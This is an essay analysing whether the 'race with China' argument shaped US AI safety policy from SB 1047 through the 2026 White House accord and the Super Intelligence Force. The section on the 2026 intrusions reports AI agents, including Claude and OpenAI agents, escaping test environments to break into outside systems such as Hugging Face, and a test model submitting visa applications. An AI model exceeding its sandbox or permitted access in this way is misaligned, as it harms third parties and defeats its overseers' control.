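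Lutnick also gave the center work that came directly from rivalry with other countries. The center was to assess foreign AI systems, including for back doors, and to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American companies. The White House's *AI Action Plan* added the task of checking whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions. That autumn the center published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

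The race framing probably changed the substance of policy here, since an agency concerned only with accidents would have little reason to test Chinese models for propaganda. But DeepSeek's sudden popularity with American users might have prompted some of this testing even without the race framing. The framing may also have helped the center survive, because officials who disliked the word "safety" could support an office that examined Chinese products. No public record shows why Lutnick kept the center.

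### California's two bills

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 by large majorities. Under the bill, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

Some opponents of the bill used the race argument. OpenAI, for example, wrote that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models because of their implications for American competitiveness and national security. Governor Gavin Newsom gave different reasons when he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models according to their size and cost, so it would miss smaller ones in dangerous uses and might give the public false confidence. When he wrote of a "race", he meant a race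 to regulate a new technology.

Newsom's published reasons for the veto may not have been his real ones. He also boasted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and fear of losing them explains the veto better than fear of China does. A company that moved from San Francisco to Texas would hurt California without affecting America's lead over China. Newsom had signed more than a dozen other AI laws that month, so he wasn't opposed to them in general.

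Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also written by state senator Scott Wiener. It drew on a report by experts Newsom had asked for advice after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But Wiener had dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the special liability for disasters.

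DeepSeek released R1 between the two bills, and fear of Chinese competition rose sharply. SB 53 was still easier to pass than SB 1047, because Wiener asked for less and Anthropic endorsed the bill. This suggests that fear of China did not decide the outcome. The race framing could have contributed to SB 53 being weaker than SB 1047, but the general resistance of California's technology industry explains this just as well.

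### The Senate's 99–1 vote

Companies that disliked state laws then turned to Congress for pre-emption, meaning a federal law that would override the state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to broadband money, so states that kept regulating AI could lose some federal funds. He and other supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would help China catch up.

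The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Many of the opponents were Republicans, including 17 governors who saw it as an attack on states' rights. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried that it would block laws protecting children online and musicians whose voices AI can imitate. She had negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it and sponsored the amendment to delete the moratorium.

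The moratorium was less unpopular than the vote suggests, because Cruz and other senators who had supported it a day earlier voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. The vote is still the clearest defeat for the race argument in the history of American AI policy. The president's party controlled both chambers, the administration backed the moratorium, and its supporters said that beating China depended on it, but senators from the same party cared more about children, artists and states' rights.

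In November, Republican leaders looked for another bill that could carry pre-emption (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but they failed again.

### The December order and the federal framework

On 11 December 2025 President Trump tried to do by executive order part of what Congress had refused to do by law. Near the start of the order he wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its AI companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. He then gave agencies several ways of putting pressure on states:

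- The attorney general would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example by arguing that they interfere with trade between states.
- The Commerce Department would list the laws it considered too onerous and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.
- Two federal commissions, for trade and communications, would look for ways to override state laws with their existing powers.
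- The president's AI and science advisers would draft a federal law.

California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

The details of the order fit domestic politics better than a race with China. Trump singled out only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said could force AI models to give false answers. He also told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety. That exception addressed the complaint that had defeated the moratorium in July and was unrelated to China's progress. The companies had been asking for pre-emption since at least March 2025. The race argument was therefore mostly a justification, though an important one, because it turned a dispute about business regulation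 into a matter of national security.

In March 2026, the White House published the advisers' draft, a set of recommendations to Congress. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarizes them as proposals to protect intellectual property and free speech, override state AI laws and create no new regulators.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower draft bill, which would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) explains that the draft covers state laws on the development of AI and would also extend a 2015 law on sharing information about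 cyberattacks. Sponsors in Congress had now shortened the proposed override from ten years to five and then to three, as one would expect if they were bargaining with opponents whom the talk of China had not convinced.

### Where pre-emption stands

States largely kept regulating AI after Trump's order. New York's governor signed a safety law for advanced models in the same month as the order, and by June 2026 a growing number of states were regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Much of this legislation is narrower than California's. It covers chatbots or automated decisions about people, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

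An executive order can't by itself cancel a state law. Federal law overrides state law under the Constitution, but Congress has to pass that law or give an agency the power to make rules that override state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025, takes this position, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The government can still sue, and the threat of losing federal money may discourage some states from passing laws.

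Democrats won the elections of 3 November 2026 and will take over the majority in January. Within two days, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Smith (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

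A compromise would probably have to combine federal safety rules with pre-emption of state AI laws. Trump wants pre-emption but, according to Duball, still opposes safety legislation. He can veto a bill that contains only safety rules, and Democrats can block one that contains only pre-emption. So as of early December, no federal law overrides or replaces the state AI laws.

### The intrusions of 2026

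In the summer of 2026, companies began to disclose that their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organizations' computers. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models taking cybersecurity tests reached the internet from the test environments and entered outside systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also reported incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

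The White House first responded on 4 August by calling in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which led to a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. The government kept the framework's contents private, which annoyed smaller companies, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

SB 53 turned out to be of limited use for this kind of accident. Its reporting requirement mostly covers events that injure or kill someone and models that deceive their own developers in dangerous ways, so it probably doesn't cover an agent that breaks into a company's servers without hurting anyone. In a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law. According to Duball, they also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't escape responsibility by saying the agents acted on their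 own.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The company signers were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump used the accord and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on an executive order of the same day to promote "super intelligence" as the new name for AI. The accord's title therefore doesn't mean that it covers only superhuman systems.

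The text takes up about a page. Mascellino describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to put in place:

1. Internal controls would monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They would cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team would check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
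3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board would receive reports from all of these people and oversee the repairs.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised it before. The signers accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

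The accord includes no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight (Wheeler 2026, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) proposes backing up the promises with binding enforcement or federal oversight. Londono (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards an industry standard, but thinks it leaves other questions about advanced AI unanswered.

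The promises may be partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and it has often done so when firms broke their published privacy policies. It might also act against a company that falsely claimed to have independent audits. But Duball points out that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the commission.

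Trump talked about the race with China all day, saying that it would have a winner and a loser and no "second place", and that America couldn't stifle AI when it was "leading by a lot". Amodei, who had been calling for a slower pace, told reporters that the companies had to work together to win and "win safely". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Both the administration and its most prominent critic in the industry could present the accord as consistent with winning.

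### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to follow it up, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. They have until its 120-day term ends on 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI.

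Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, is building a system for companies to warn the government early about break-ins, hacks and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It could cover the incidents that SB 53 misses. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. According to Stan, the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

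The task force's leaders told the companies that slow notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they have no new law to enforce. So far they have worked through voluntary deadlines and a request to the president's science council for a report on risk. If a company missed a deadline, the task force could embarrass it or perhaps cost it government contracts.

Meanwhile the administration renamed the testing center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In early November the Associated Press reported that officials at the center, which is part of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The AP report raised concerns about the center's independence.

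Those concerns are reasonable even if nobody has interfered with a test. The center evaluates models from companies whose leaders meet the president regularly, and it also compares American models with Chinese ones. A White House that talks constantly about leading in AI has an interest in the results of both. But AI safety had also become an election issue, and most presidents want control over a subject that can hurt them politically, which could explain the request without the race framing.

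### Comparing the decisions

The table's last column gives the interpretation that best fits the evidence on each decision. "Irrelevant" means that the race argument did not determine the outcome, even if people used it.

| Decision | Race argument | Outcome | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, September 2024 | Used by opponents in industry, not by the governor | Veto | Mostly irrelevant |
| Biden's order, January 2025 | Prominent in the replacement order | Revoked | Justification |
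| Safety institute, June 2025 | Behind the new work on foreign models | Renamed; voluntary testing continued | Partly a cause |
| Moratorium on state laws, July 2025 | Used by supporters | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 | Irrelevant |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Used against state laws in general | Signed | Irrelevant |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | In the opening passage | Pressure on states, which kept regulating | Justification |
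| Federal framework, March 2026 | Inherited from the December order | No law by early December 2026 | Justification |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Used by Trump and by Amodei | Voluntary controls and audits | Irrelevant to having an accord; a justification for keeping it voluntary |

The race framing was most successful where one official could act alone and least successful where many people had to agree. This may reflect presidential power more than persuasion. A president who already wants to revoke an order can do so without persuading anyone, but one who wants to override state laws has to convince senators who have their own priorities.

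A table of decisions also misses proposals that nobody made. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman recommended to a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency license the most powerful models. Two years later, at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race," he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. By then, no serious plan for licensing remained in Congress.

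Altman had other reasons to change his mind. OpenAI had become a much bigger business, and the new administration was hostile to regulation. But the race framing gave him a respectable way to publicly reverse his position, and it may have discouraged legislators from proposing licences at all. If so, it influenced safety rules more than the votes and vetoes suggest.

### Two readings of the accord

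One reading is that events outweighed the race framing. American estimates of China's lag hardly changed in 2026, and Trump was as sure of the lead in September as he had been in the spring, so neither can explain why his administration suddenly wanted a safety agreement after a year of fighting safety rules. The intrusions can explain it, because they came first and the promise to stop models from entering systems in unintended ways matches almost exactly what had gone wrong.

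Public pressure probably also mattered. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The elections were five weeks away, and many communities were fighting new data centers. At the same press conference, Trump promised that the companies would make large contributions to those communities. The effects of public pressure and the incidents are hard to separate, since news of the break-ins must have frightened some respondents.

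The administration gave up very little, which limits this reading. The companies had already adopted some of the measures, and nobody will fine them if they stop.

The other reading is that the race framing explains that weakness. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that by treating technological primacy as a matter of national security, the administration can call any slowing of American AI strategically dangerous. On this view, the intrusions forced Trump to act, and the race framing ensured that whatever he did would be voluntary for companies. His own words support this, since he gave America's lead as a reason not to stifle the technology.

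But he had several other reasons to keep the accord voluntary. He told reporters that the models were very complex and that an outsider would struggle to examine them, a reason that doesn't depend on competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that agreement in Congress was "elusive" and that technical progress had already made an earlier set of bipartisan proposals obsolete. AI executives and investors were among the largest donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president, and Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million. The March framework shows that the preference for voluntary measures predated the crisis.

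Biden too began with voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven companies agreed, among other things, to let outsiders test their models. Three months later he added the reporting requirement under the Defense Production Act. Voluntary promises are an easy first step for any president, because they need no vote in Congress and companies rarely refuse. Trump could have used the same law to require reporting, though it would be a doubtful basis for requiring audits or board committees. Biden also wanted to beat China, so the race framing can't by itself explain why Trump has not followed voluntary promises with a requirement.

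The race argument also gives little reason to prefer voluntary rules to binding ones. Audits and board committees take the same time whether a company adopts them voluntarily or because the law requires them. A company that intended to keep its promises would lose almost no ground to China if Congress made the accord compulsory. It could reasonably fear that a law would be rigid, or that regulators would demand more later. But if binding rules would slow the companies down much more, the most likely reason is that some of them don't plan to do everything they agreed to.

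The incidents and the approaching election therefore explain why the accord exists much better than the race with China does. The race framing was at most one of several reasons for keeping the accord voluntary, and Trump's general dislike of regulation would probably have kept it voluntary anyway. A second serious intrusion would test this. If the administration then accepted binding rules even though the US lead over China had not grown, the race would not have been the reason it didn't accept them in September.
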